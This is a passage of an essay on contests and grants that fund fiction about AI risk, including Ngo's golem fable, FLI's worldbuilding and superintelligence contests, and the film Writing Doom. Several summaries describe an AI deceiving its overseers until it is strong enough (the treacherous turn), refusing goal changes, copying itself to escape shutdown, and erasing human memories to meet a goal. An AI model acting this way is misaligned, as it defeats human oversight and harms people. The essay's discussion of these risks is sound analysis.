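The first prize went to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In his *The King and the Golem* (2023), a king who has everything except someone to trust promises riches to whoever brings him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom. A farmer brings a plow he knows perfectly, but it sinks too deep in the palace's richer soil. A merchant brings a dying beggar with nothing to gain from betrayal, and the king wins the beggar over at once by offering him revenge on the people who wronged him. A mother brings a daughter she has raised to do only good. The king forbids anyone to discipline the girl for a month, and by the end of it she is as wild as any child in the palace.

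The king has a golem built, and his scholars write its instructions on a scroll inside it. He tests it for years. He corrects each mistake, tempts it with freedom and fame, and lets it do as it likes in the palace, and it behaves perfectly. Meanwhile the scribes keep adding to its knowledge, until the king realizes that it is wiser than he is and that he could no longer detect a plot. The golem offers to prove its loyalty by standing inside a building and setting fire to it on his order. The king sees that a golem clever enough to predict he would call off the order could make the same offer just to win his trust. The golem agrees that an untrustworthy golem might do so, but says its instructions compel it to be honest. No scribe can check this, because the instructions have become too long. The story ends at sunset with the two of them facing each other and the king holding his crown.

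The early failures show why it is risky to generalize from good behavior. The plow worked in the soil where the farmer had used it, and the girl was good as long as somebody punished her for being bad. Her part of the story comes closest to the fable about inner misalignment that Bard had wanted, since her mother meant to teach goodness and may instead have taught her to avoid punishment. The golem is harder to judge because it never fails. Its good conduct would reassure the king if it were weaker than he is, but it can now foresee his tests, so he learns little when it passes them and would have to read the scroll instead. Ngo also leaves open whether the golem is entirely honest. If it is, a king who gets rid of it throws away the source of his kingdom's wealth for nothing.

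The story covers a good part of the brief without using any of its vocabulary. It's less clear that the contest prompted Ngo to write it. He posted it in the last week of September 2023, shortly before the deadline, but he wrote fiction regularly. *Book Announcement* (Ngo, 2025) describes a collection of 22 of his stories, mostly revised versions of ones he had already put online. He might well have written the fable anyway, and $1,500 is a small inducement.

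Sasi had also planned an anthology of work from the retreat, along with other stories the organizers admired. No such book seems to have appeared in the three years since. Ngo's collection, due in December 2025, is one author's work, so it doesn't fulfill that plan.

### The argument under the announcement

The first reader to comment on the 2023 announcement liked the idea but worried that the stories would "just stay in the EA blogosphere", because they used language that only insiders enjoy or because nobody tried to show them to anyone else.

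A past winner of top prizes in both the 2021 contest and the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest agreed, and reported that even winning stories don't usually circulate much. They thought the real impact would come from one story that spread far beyond the movement, but that such a story is very hard to write on purpose. They recommended starting with something that had already spread, such as a popular tweet or an old essay by Yudkowsky, and giving it better illustrations or turning it into a video. They were doing this at Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that often adapts work already popular among effective altruists. Even so, they thought $3,000 was a reasonable price for a chance at the next viral story.

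Another commenter asked why anyone needed new stories, when writers have been imagining artificial minds since *Frankenstein* in 1818 and a sponsor could collect the best of their work. The commenter admitted that older stories leave out the last 10 or 20 years of thinking about AI safety. They also guessed that a tweet would bring a few hundred viewers to a video but fewer than ten readers to a short story, and suggested treating the entries as pitches for films.

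Sasi accepted most of this. The contest already let people nominate existing stories, and the organizers had discussed asking for the rights to older stories and publishing them alongside the new ones. If the contest produced a few good stories, Sasi expected it would be worth turning them into animations or short audiobooks.

This did happen to the winner, *The King and the Golem*, which Rational Animations released as a film in November 2024 with almost no changes to the text. On LessWrong's *Parables and Fables*, a list of such stories, the original has 190 points and the animation has 70. These points come from people who already visit LessWrong, so they don't measure the film's audience on YouTube.

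Following the advice to adapt proven stories avoids paying for failures, but someone still has to write the originals. The advice also depends on which audience a story has succeeded with. If effective altruists have passed an essay around for years, that shows only that effective altruists like it, which was the first commenter's worry.

### What the lottery is worth

A contest's expected value is the chance that it produces a hit multiplied by the value of a hit. The contest is worth running if its expected value exceeds its cost. Nobody has measured either quantity for stories about AI, so the numbers below are invented, only to show how the argument works.

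Suppose a contest costs $30,000, including the organizers' time, and attracts 100 entries. A hit is a story that brings in 30 researchers who would otherwise have done something else. If the sponsor would pay $100,000 for each of them, a hit is worth $3 million. Suppose also that, in a pool of writing as good as the one that produced HPMOR, one story in 5,000 becomes a hit. A hundred entries of that quality would have about a 2% chance of including a hit, so the contest's expected value would be 2% of $3 million, or $60,000, which is twice its cost.

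| Illustrative case | Chance per entry | Chance per contest | Value of a hit | Expected value | After the $30,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool as good as HPMOR's | 1 in 5,000 | 2% | $3 million | $60,000 | +$30,000 |
| Half as good | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $3 million | $30,000 | $0 |
| A tenth as good | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | $3 million | $6,000 | –$24,000 |
| A tenth as good, and a hit brings in only 3 extra researchers | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | $300,000 | $600 | –$29,400 |

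The contest looks excellent if its entries are as promising as HPMOR was, but a waste of money if they are a tenth as promising. The last row adds the first commenter's worry that even a very popular story might circulate mainly among people who would have found the subject anyway. A hit would then be worth much less, and this discount multiplies with the one for less promising entries.

There are good reasons to expect a weaker pool. Yudkowsky had already written the Sequences when he started HPMOR, and he spent five years on it, while the entrants in 2023 had about two months and 6,000 words. Readers on a fan fiction site had also picked HPMOR from far more stories than any panel of judges could read. But a prize may persuade a gifted writer to try a subject they would never have thought of. The contests could also draw on existing fiction through nominations, and two of the eight honorable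 mentions in 2021 went to work submitted by someone other than the author.

A sponsor who spends less can break even much more easily. Under the same invented figures, a contest with 36 entries and $3,000 in prizes, roughly the size of AI Fables, could recover its prize money from a pool only about a seventh as good as HPMOR's. That supports the past winner's view that the sum was worth risking, although the calculation leaves out the retreat and the judges' time.

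Neither contest has produced anything as influential as HPMOR, but two failures are almost no evidence about whether such contests are worth funding. Even if each had a 2% chance of success, both would fail 96% of the time. A sponsor would have to run about 34 contests, at a total cost of around $1 million, to have even odds of seeing one success.

Sponsors could learn more from how widely the ordinary entries are read and shared. EA Forum's *Creative Writing Contest* page, which collects the entries, shows 378 points and 47 comments for the 2021 winner, but 39 points and no comments for the post announcing the 2023 winners. Those figures cover only the sponsors' own forum. If sponsors also recorded how many people read each story elsewhere, and how many of those readers sent it to a friend, they would have some idea of the odds of a hit long before one appeared.

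## The case for paying people to imagine good futures: the 2022 worldbuilding contest

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest could be useful with far fewer readers than a contest for the next influential story, which succeeds only if many people read the winner. Teams had to work out in detail how the world might reach 2045 with very powerful AI and still be in good shape, and the institute's staff planned to search the entries for policies and projects. The public was supposed to benefit later, once writers and filmmakers had turned some of the worlds into stories.

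### A future to aim at

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, explained the reasoning behind it in the institute's interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Aguirre argued that someone who plans for a good career and a happy family won't get exactly the life they pictured, but will probably come closer to it than someone with no plans. He thought that society had mostly stopped setting itself such goals and was going wherever technology and markets took it.

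Aguirre also compared society to a parent. A good parent imagines a child being hit by a car and takes precautions, but a parent who imagines only accidents will miss the child's opportunities. Films and novels had put a great deal of effort into imagining disasters. Aguirre agreed that this was useful, but he argued that avoiding destruction leaves many possible futures open, and people can't start working toward one until they have some idea what it looks like.

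Yelizarova thought hopeful futures were much harder to imagine than disasters, because a detailed one has to include solutions to the world's most pressing problems. That difficulty is a reason to pay people to imagine them. She hoped some of the solutions would be institutions or policies that the institute could pursue in real life.

In 2019 the institute had brought 40 or 50 people together for the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where they acted out life in an imagined future under similar rules. They came up with the idea of AI assistants that owe their users the kind of legal duty a lawyer owes a client, so that an assistant couldn't secretly work for another company. Aguirre said that this idea had led to two published papers, and he doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise. He credited the need to imagine the future in detail. A writer has to decide who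 owns a self-driving car and whether it spies on its passengers once a character gets into one after an evening of drinking, but not when simply stating that people in 2045 have such cars.

The Future of Life Institute listed four goals in its EA Forum announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*: to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms, gather ideas for its policy work, find collaborators outside its existing network, and improve its messages to the public. Recruiting AI safety researchers was not one of them, so it would be unfair to judge the contest by how many it produced. The search for collaborators comes closest, since the institute hoped to meet people with technical skills, but it was also looking for artists and policy specialists, and helping with a project is very different from taking up alignment research.

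The goal about messages came from a worry about the institute's own warnings. If a vivid picture of disaster makes people react to the possibility, however unlikely, they may turn against the technology altogether. The institute thought promising to reduce the risk wouldn't fix this, because such a promise gives people no reason to accept any risk. People would need to hear what they stood to gain, which the institute had found hard to describe.

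### Rules, entries and prizes

The brief fixed the outcome, and the teams had to explain how the world got there. The year is 2045, and AGI, meaning AI at least as good as a human at every task, has existed for at least five years. AI is transforming one sector of the economy after another. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There has been no major war or global disaster. Life is not dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

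Every entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a change in GDP, for each year
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- short answers to 14 questions, on subjects from life expectancy to how people find fulfillment
- one original picture, video, piece of music or other work that wasn't text

The first of the 14 questions was how the world had kept AGI safe and under control. All the parts had to fit together, so a treaty in the timeline might affect a character's working day.

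The contest required a lot of work, but 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute. The judges chose 20 finalists and ranked them after a month of public comment.

The Future of Life Institute advertised $100,000 in prizes, or "$100,000 plus" in its *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022), while IEEE Spectrum's *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) reported up to $140,000. The higher figure is the most the institute could have paid. The institute offered one prize of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, and the judges could award another $10,000 at their discretion, for a total of $70,000. It paid larger teams more to encourage collaboration, with double for a team of five, so the total would have been $140,000 if every winner had been a team of five. The institute probably paid less, because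 first prize went to one person.

Eight worlds won the top prizes, with *To Light* in first place. The Future of Life Institute had announced two second prizes, but its later podcast series, *Imagine A World* (2023), lists three worlds in second place: *Core Central*, *Peace Through Prophecy* and *Crossing Points*.

| World | Team size | What happens with AI |
|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | 1 | A global alliance builds a safe AGI after tests expose a dangerous one |
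| *Core Central* | 7 | A single AGI, divided into linked parts, helps to govern every country |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | 3 | Governments learn to make wiser decisions and agree on a plan for safe superintelligence |
| *Crossing Points* | 5 | People pay attention to those whom the designers of new technology had overlooked |
| *Digital Nations* | 3 | More than 1,000 AGIs, raised like children, live with people in nations that have no territory |
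| *AI for the People* | 3 | Citizens chosen at random help make the laws, and AI lets people talk with animals |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | 3 | The only AGI is in quarantine, while lesser AI systems split society into separate realities |
| *Computing Counsel* | 3 | AI advisers help people make better decisions |

### How two of the worlds survive

Mako Yass of Auckland wrote *To Light* by himself. He expects that developers who keep training more powerful systems will suddenly find that one of them is making its own plans and can no longer be turned off, and that they won't get a second try. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast episode about his world, he described a way to detect the danger before release. Researchers learn to decode how an AI stores its knowledge, then read what it predicts will happen after its release. This bypasses the part of the system that communicates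 with people, which might give a false answer. The host, Guillaume Riesen, gave the example of a research team reporting that a new AI predicts humans will be extinct within 50 years of its release.

In Yass's story, fear of a result like this leads to a global alliance, whose researchers build a safe AGI in secure virtual spaces. Virtual reality also makes an arms race harder. By 2037 the average user spends nearly 90% of the waking day in it, through what look like ordinary glasses. Users can meet people from other organizations as easily as colleagues. Once AI is safe, dove-shaped drones deliver a medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life, and everyone gets an equal share of humanity's future resources. The main remaining conflict is over the few people who refuse the medicine and choose to grow old and die.

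Yass thought it might be very hard to get past a system's false answers if developers keep building on language models, which learn to lie before they learn to care what is true. He wasn't sure what would make companies look for bad news about their own products, beyond public money and self-preservation. He also said that most of the story is about how people probably couldn't build such an alliance yet.

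*Core Central* came from a team at two Cambridge research centers, one of them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes the team's world, *Meraki*, where the largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Antarctica. It runs Core Central, the system that directs regional Cores and specialized ones for tasks such as health care. Most people find the Cores too alien to deal with, so they talk to Avatars, friendly machines that work as teachers, doctors and therapists. An Avatar has some individuality, as team member John Burden explained in an earlier CSER announcement (2022), but it exchanges information with Core Central almost constantly.

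This world gets through the dangerous years because several AI systems run out of control early on, without destroying anything essential, and governments respond by paying for much more alignment research. Burden and his teammate Henry Shevlin discussed what such an accident might look like in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on *Core Central*. In one example, which they took from an online video, a company builds an AI to remove unlicensed music from the internet. The AI discovers that people also remember unlicensed music, and it erases decades of songs from their memories. Researchers in *Core Central* have "intent analysis", which reveals the steps an AI plans to take as well as its goal, so they would see that the plan involved people's brains and stop it.

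The world has a second safeguard, a United Nations agency in which about 10,000 people work alongside parts of the AI to make sure no Core drifts from human values. The team pointed out that the agency can only keep an aligned system aligned. A system that starts with the wrong goal would resist correction, much as the paperclip AI resists being shut down. The good outcome therefore depends on the intent analysis, which the team couldn't explain because nobody yet knows how it would work.

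By 2043 every government relies on the Cores, because countries that refused saw their neighbors do better. The timeline ends just before a vote on merging all countries into one. Aguirre had said that the contest's version of 2045 would not have a single world government, so the team chose an ending that barely stayed within the rules. They weren't entirely comfortable with it and acknowledged that so much central control could become totalitarian.

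The two worlds have very different politics, but people in both need a way to read an AI's plans by examining its internals. Ngo's king had the same need once his golem's scroll grew too long for any scribe to check. Neither entry provides a method, but both show why someone should look for one.

### "Easy mode"

Many of the first readers on the EA Forum thought the brief assumed the hard part was already solved. Some thought the rules couldn't all be true at once. They expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes too fast and strange to predict. If so, no plausible story could include five years of AGI with the United States, the European Union and China still balancing one another as before.

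A commenter called kokotajlod complained that writers who have to reach a good ending will play on "easy mode", assuming convenient values for facts that partly determine how well things go but that nobody can change. These include how hard alignment turns out to be, how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level, and whether early accidents give a clear warning. Suppose that in January 2020 somebody had asked for stories in which COVID did little harm. People would have described a milder virus, better masks and a more obedient public. A government that based its policy on those stories might have ordered lockdowns strict enough to do damage but too weak to control the virus. The commenter objected only to stories in which people are lucky, and accepted those in which they succeed at something very difficult.

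The harshest critic, Czynski, called the contest dishonest. Yudkowsky had argued in his essay *Eutopia Is Scary* that a truly good future would seem strange and frightening to people today. Czynski concluded that a contest requiring a familiar-looking future could produce only false comfort. Others replied that 2045 was only meant to be an early stage, and that people with a safe superintelligence might ask it to change things slowly. kokotajlod suggested a version in which the AI holds all the real power but leaves many decisions to the old governments because people like it that way. This would satisfy the rules, though probably not as the organizers intended.

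The organizers' main answer was that entries had to be plausible and consistent but didn't have to predict the most likely future. One organizer also pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site, where users gave about a 20% chance that going from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years. That is high enough to show that the scenario wasn't absurd, but it also means the forecasters thought it about four times as likely to be wrong as right, even before considering its other conditions, peace and a balance of power. On January 21 the institute added a note to its announcement explaining that the rules were meant to make entrants work out exactly how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives.

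A reader with no connection to the institute made a better argument for the contest, arguing that ambitious companies often begin with a detailed but unlikely plan, such as building a private rocket, paying for bigger ones with NASA contracts, and using the profits from a satellite network to reach Mars. Writing down the steps helps people try them, even if the odds are poor.

Once the finalists' entries were public, readers could judge how justified the worry was. Jackson Wagner, a finalist on the *Peace Through Prophecy* team who had won a second prize in the 2021 writing contest, returned to the discussion and admitted making better government look effortless. Wagner also wrote that many other entries were surprisingly gloomy about big corporations and the climate, but that their creators didn't seem to realize alignment was difficult.

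*World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* describes the world of one finalist, Rebecca Rapple, who imagined an AGI called TAI that is connected to nearly everyone's brain. People don't directly control TAI, but they trust it because it has told them that it loves every soul. This is a weak reason for trust, since an AI that wanted to take over would have every reason to tell them the same thing. The contest had asked entrants directly how their AGI stayed safe, but that was evidently not enough to make them treat safety as a hard problem.

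Three of the best entries still needed the kind of luck that kokotajlod had described. The warning is a frightening test result in *To Light* and runaway systems in *Core Central*. According to an unsigned working note at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, *Peace Through Prophecy* has US and Chinese military AI systems set each other off and sink a few ships, and the shock helps bring about a global agreement. Each warning is bad enough to make governments cooperate but mild enough that they still can, whereas real accidents may be too mild or too severe.

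Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, had stronger doubts than most of the critics, although his team won a third prize. The team's entry, *Hall of Mirrors*, was mostly his vision. Its world has only one AGI, which its developers keep in quarantine. They let it compose music and write about a few approved subjects, and they carefully screen even the people who listen to the music. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on this world, Vassar said that allowing the AGI any more influence would end the world almost immediately. He called it "extremely contrived" that AGI could arrive even as fast as it does in his story and people could still handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

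Vassar still expected humanity to survive, but only because he thought AGI would take much longer to develop than it does in the story. The forum commenters had complained that too little would happen in the five years after AGI, whereas he thought the brief had AGI arriving too soon for anyone to be ready.

Vassar called his world close to the best case and thought its society was at least 70% likely to collapse well before 2045. He had tried not to rely on any single event with less than about a 10% chance. That limit is sensible for one event, but a good outcome may need several unlikely events, and three independent events with a 10% chance each have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all happening.

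The institute's answer works for its first goal, because people can decide whether they would like to live in a world without believing that it is likely. It works much less well for the second goal, because a policy taken from one of these worlds has to work without the luck in the story. kokotajlod suggested judging entries harshly if they relied on convenient facts, and warning anyone who planned to use the results. An organizer agreed that it was more interesting to see people bring about a good outcome than get lucky, and promised to consider changing the rules. A future sponsor could address the problem with little effort by asking each team for a fifth item, a list of everything in its world that nobody could have controlled. The policies to investigate would be those that still made sense without anything on that list.

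### Scenes without a threat

Stanford University tried a stricter rule on a much smaller scale. *Stories for the Future 2024* (Levent, 2025) describes a day-and-a-half workshop for 11 science fiction filmmakers and AI researchers. Each filmmaker worked with a researcher to turn a research paper into a scene. The scene had to include AI but could not be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI is a person.

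These are the two most familiar plots about AI, so banning them directly pushes writers to look for others. Starting from a real paper also makes plausibility much easier, since a writer describing one piece of research doesn't have to explain how the whole world stayed safe until 2045. But a writer who can't treat AI as a threat can't easily show how people overcame one. In the institute's contest, the danger remained part of each world's history, and entrants were asked how people had dealt with it. Even the cheerful entries are therefore AI-risk fiction, while most of the Stanford scenes are not. The Stanford scenes could give an audience new ideas about what AI is for, but a sponsor who wants people to understand alignment would gain little from copying the workshop.

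### After the prizes

The institute had talked about working with screenwriters and filmmakers, or placing some of the stories with major publications, and Yelizarova wanted storytellers to use the worlds. *Imagine A World*, an eight-episode podcast in which Riesen interviewed the winners, came out in September and October 2023. The institute stated in every episode that it didn't endorse the ideas. No film, show or novel set in one of the winning worlds seems to have followed.

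Real projects that came from an entry are also hard to find. The institute drew attention to Tuvalu, a Pacific island state that "went virtual" a few months after the Kenyan team wrote about nations without territory in *Digital Nations*. But Tuvalu did this because the rising sea threatens its land, and there is no sign that its government had heard of the contest.

The Windfall Trust is a more plausible candidate for the contest's influence, though nobody seems to have credited a winning world with the idea. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a talk by Yelizarova, describes a planned body that would hold part of the profits if AI companies ever became extremely rich, and pay everyone a basic income, starting with the poorest. This is similar to the equal shares in *To Light*. Future of Life Institute's *Anna Yelizarova*, a staff profile, lists her as leading both the trust and the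 contest, so the similarity could easily come from her interest in both.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, reused the format for its own worldbuilding challenge, also set in 2045. First prize went to a world in which AI-powered prediction markets improve democracy, according to the institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. *Peace Through Prophecy* had also relied on prediction markets, which let people bet on future events so that others can use the odds as forecasts.

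In a note at BlueDot Impact, one reader looked for usable ideas in the winning worlds. The reader summarized how three of them make AI safe, gave up trying to understand what a Core was, and concluded that the exercise had been less helpful than expected. This is only one reader, but the institute had hoped the entries would inspire practical work among readers of this kind. The 2019 summit did better with about a seventh as many people. Its participants met in person, and those who had the idea about loyal assistants could write the papers themselves.

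The contest had a clearer effect on some of the people who entered. Lara Mani, who assembled the *Core Central* team, studies how to communicate the risk of global catastrophes. She told Riesen that this was one of the first times some of the team, herself included, had tried to think optimistically about the future, and that they held back for much of the process before relaxing into it. This is some evidence that the contest served the institute's first goal, though it comes from professionals who already knew the dangers well. Mani had also seen why the second goal is difficult. She said that before COVID, many groups had run serious pandemic-preparedness exercises and produced long lists of recommendations that governments often never adopted.

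## The case that the public, not researchers, is the right audience

Mani had seen governments ignore careful advice about pandemics. Some of the people who worry most about AI expect alignment research to have as little effect, because it won't help if companies build a superintelligence before the researchers have finished. They argue that only governments can make the companies wait, and that elected governments respond to voters. They conclude that public and political attention is what's scarce, and that a story should be judged by how many newcomers to the subject understand it.

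### Why MIRI turned to the public

MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, was one of the organizations that changed its mind. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) announced that it now put policy and public communication ahead of technical alignment research. It wanted to persuade the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI worldwide. In an earlier update, MIRI (2024) had explained that the release of ChatGPT and other events had made people, including policymakers, much more willing to discuss extinction, so useful regulation seemed more likely.

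Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, argued that legislators normally compromise, which would weaken a strong law until it was useless. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong one only if they understood for themselves that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Many lawmakers can't check such a claim, so MIRI also had to reach some of the advisers they trust, especially in national security. It had to reach the public too, because elected lawmakers want to please voters. Duleba planned a short book for general readers and was considering film.

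Duleba didn't want to give up on technical readers. They are the hardest to sway with a charismatic campaign for the other side, and she thought only they could hold MIRI to a high standard. Turning to the public weakens that check, since most viewers of a film about superintelligence can't tell whether its arguments are sound.

The Future of Life Institute presented a slightly different theory in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a program of up to $5 million in grants for work with unions, religious groups and the general public. The institute argued that polls already find widespread alarm about AI, but lawmakers underestimate it among their own constituents and so feel little pressure to act, especially when technology companies are lobbying them.

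If that is right, getting worried people to contact their representatives may do more good than making a film to worry a few more. But people can worry about AI without understanding the danger. The institute pointed out in 2024 that surveys find people concerned about AI, while public debate rarely reaches the basic point that humanity should expect to lose control of machines more capable than people in every way. A story could help get that point across.

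### Superintelligence Imagined

The Future of Life Institute made this point in the brief for *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest that ran from May 31 to August 31, 2024. Entries had to help an audience of the entrant's choice answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The institute defined a superintelligence as a system that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. It accepted entries in any format but, unlike the sponsors of the 2021 writing contest, did not accept previously published work.

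The judges used three criteria. The most important was how effectively an entry conveyed the risks to its intended audience, and the institute suggested testing a prototype on members of that audience first. The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility, because an unrealistic danger is unlikely to make anyone take the issue seriously. The third was how easily the work could reach many people in many settings. Aguirre told FAD Magazine that the public had to understand superintelligence because companies were increasingly putting the public at risk.

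The institute received more than 180 entries. Most of the nine judges worked in communications, the arts or AI ethics. One was the institute's communications director, and another headed compliance for Google's hardware division. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but it was so impressed by *Writing Doom*, a short film by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd, that it added a grand prize of $20,000, raising the pool to $70,000. It announced the winners on October 25.

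Three of the other five winning entries were also fiction. One was a set of magazine covers from the future, and another was a graphic novel about a captain who debates superintelligence with her ship's AI on the way home from Mars. In the third, Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, a president announces a plan to an ecstatic audience, but the people who have to carry it out don't know why it needs so many data centers and aren't allowed to ask. The remaining two were explanatory videos. Dr Waku, a YouTuber who made one of them, interviewed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. Few winners of any of these contests have said so directly what the prize added.

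The judges often complained about length. One struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated introduction, and another thought a 34-minute film could lose more than half its length. HPMOR would have done badly here, since a contest for the general public favors work people can finish in one sitting.

### A villain nobody can write

*Writing Doom* takes place in the writers' room of a serious television drama about the British intelligence services and future technology. The network's executives have decided that the sixth season's villain will be a superintelligence. A new writer, Max, is doing a doctorate in machine learning. He got the job because fans liked his fan fiction about the show so much that they petitioned for him.

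Nobody in the writers' room has to care about AI safety to take part in the discussion. The writers want a villain that their heroes can defeat after a struggle long enough to fill a season, so they have a reason to raise all the usual objections to the idea that AI is dangerous. Each objection would be a way for the heroes to win.

The writers begin with the AI's motive, since a machine can't want anything. Max answers with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Its makers in effect told it to maximize its chance of winning. A much more general system with the same goal might take over the world's computers and electricity to study chess, and millions would starve as hospitals and food supplies failed. They then try kinder goals. An AI told to cure cancer might seize the same computers to test every drug compound. One told to increase happiness, which somebody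 defines as dopamine, might put a trillion rats in cages and feed them heroin.

Such a clever machine would know what its makers meant, but it might not act on that knowledge. People know that sex evolved to feel good because it leads to babies, and they invented condoms anyway.

To explain why people can't just watch the machine and turn it off when it misbehaves, Max asks the skeptics to imagine a five-year-old who has inherited a multi-billion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is smarter than the child and knows the child is watching, so a thief will behave well until he has control. This is the treacherous turn, as in Ngo's story of the king and the golem. Shepherd adds that the child is more likely to choose the thief, because an honest adult won't allow ice cream for dinner every night, while a thief will say that ice cream is great for your teeth. Developers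 who train an AI by approving or disapproving of its answers could make the same mistake.

The writers then play a game in which one team moves for humanity and the other for the AI. The human team asks the AI to let them change its goals, and it refuses. Max suggests that humans developed a sense of harmony to help them judge their surroundings by sounds such as running water or birdsong, and that the love of music was a side effect. People wouldn't give up music just because it didn't serve their genes. They even cut down trees to make guitars, and an AI with a goal just as strange might treat humans the way people treat those trees. The human team tries force, but the AI has already copied itself. When they decide to shut down every power grid on Earth, Max asks how they would persuade everyone to do it at once, against an enemy they can't see.

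Someone demands to know how the AI would kill people. Max doesn't know. He can't predict which moves Stockfish will make against him either, but he can predict that he will lose. When a colleague protests that this isn't fair, Max agrees and says that audiences have learned from Western stories to believe every fight can be won.

This is the cleverest part of the film because it explains why television handles the subject badly. A realistic superintelligence leaves the heroes nothing to do, but a beatable one teaches the audience that somebody will save the day. Over the phone, the producers suggest that the writers "drop the super" and write a normal AI story. The writers find a better solution by moving the season to the present and making it about people trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, at least until researchers understand what they're doing. The film thus presents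 its policy recommendation as the answer to a plot problem, after the audience has watched every other ending fail.

Some of the argument is weaker than it sounds. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so the stronger player nearly always wins. A new superintelligence would have incomplete information and, at first, would depend on hardware that people control, so its intelligence would not guarantee victory in the same way. Max partly answers this by supposing that the AI would hide its intentions until it was strong enough. He also admits that the arguments are fuzzy, that experts disagree about whether such a system could arrive in 2030 or 2070, and that some of the best counterarguments question what it means for an AI to have a goal. But these admissions take up only a few lines, and the skeptics lose every round of the game.

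Shepherd also stays close to the sponsor's message. Near the end, the writers hear that people who create something generally smarter than themselves "lose control by default", a phrase that also appears in the institute's brief. The phrase is common among people who worry about AI, so Shepherd may well have picked it up elsewhere.

### From a question to an essay

The institute gave entrants much less freedom the next year. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, which opened for submissions in November 2025, required every piece to engage with *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre, by then the institute's executive director, that calls for closing the gates on AGI and superintelligence. The institute advised entrants to set aside two or three hours to read it. Entries had to spread the essay's ideas and, among other things, "motivate action in the real world". Aguirre and his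 colleagues judged them.

In 2022 the institute specified a happy ending and asked teams to explain how the world reached it. The 2024 question already assumed that superintelligence might threaten humanity, but entrants could decide how, and the recommended reading included arguments that it would not. In 2025 the essay described both the danger and the remedy, and entrants mostly had to present them attractively.

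The institute suggested a video summary, a comic book version, the diagrams the essay should have had, and part of a political party's platform. It also suggested a 3,000-word story about a person in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish. *When the Machines Remembered Us* (Adekoya, 2025), one of the entries, is about an economist in Lagos in 2050 who looks back on how the world moved from near-chaos to cooperation. Adekoya chose the setting and character, but the outline is the institute's. This entry shows how easily an example in a brief can become a plot, but it can't show how the other writers worked.

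The 2025 rules were better in two respects. The judges now scored creative execution separately, and they offered grants of at least $500 to help promote winners who had a good plan for reaching an audience.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), published that December, more than 300 entries came in. The institute awarded over $100,000 to five grand prize winners, ten runners-up and nine special prize winners. The grand prizes, worth $10,000 each, went to:

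- *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, a board game in which two players try to find four ways of containing an AGI before six disasters occur
- *The Alignment Game*, by Radina Kraeva, in which the player makes seven decisions as a government official in charge of AI and reaches one of six futures
- *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, a 3D animation about the race to AGI and four measures to prevent an uncontrolled one
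- *The Choice Before Us*, by Nick Shapiro, a game about running an AI startup under growing pressure
- *The Button*, by Vaibhav Jain, a short story about an alignment researcher who is terrified that her company will win the race

Games suit a fixed message well, because players can try the alternatives instead of being told those are wrong. But the designer decides what each choice does. Justin Liang, a judge in 2024, enjoyed a management game called *Ctrl+Cmd* but couldn't see why nearly every technological advance seemed to make society worse off. A player who knows less about AI than Liang could easily mistake the designer's assumptions for something they had discovered by playing.

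### Paying people who already have an audience

Most contest winners have to find their own viewers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* instead supports creators who already have an audience. It favors ideas that could bring the subject to new audiences and, above all, people who would discuss AI safety regularly. Its examples, none of them fiction, include a TikTok account for daily AI news, a newsletter explaining research papers and a short series on jobs by an existing education channel. The priorities announced in September 2026 leave more room for fiction, since they include what losing control of AI could look like.

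The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), a grant listed on May 12, is aimed more directly at storytellers. The institute recommended $250,000 for Romain Vakilitabar to engage storytellers in covering AI safety in mass media, working with PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange. No film or series seems to have come out of it yet, but television usually takes longer than the less than seven months since the listing.

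Rational Animations, the YouTube studio that filmed *The King and the Golem* in 2024, has received far more funding. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs*, puts the 2024 grant at about $2.98 million over two years. A later version, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024), gives exactly half that amount in euros, or about $1.5 million.

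| Project | Year | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 |
| Rational Animations | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
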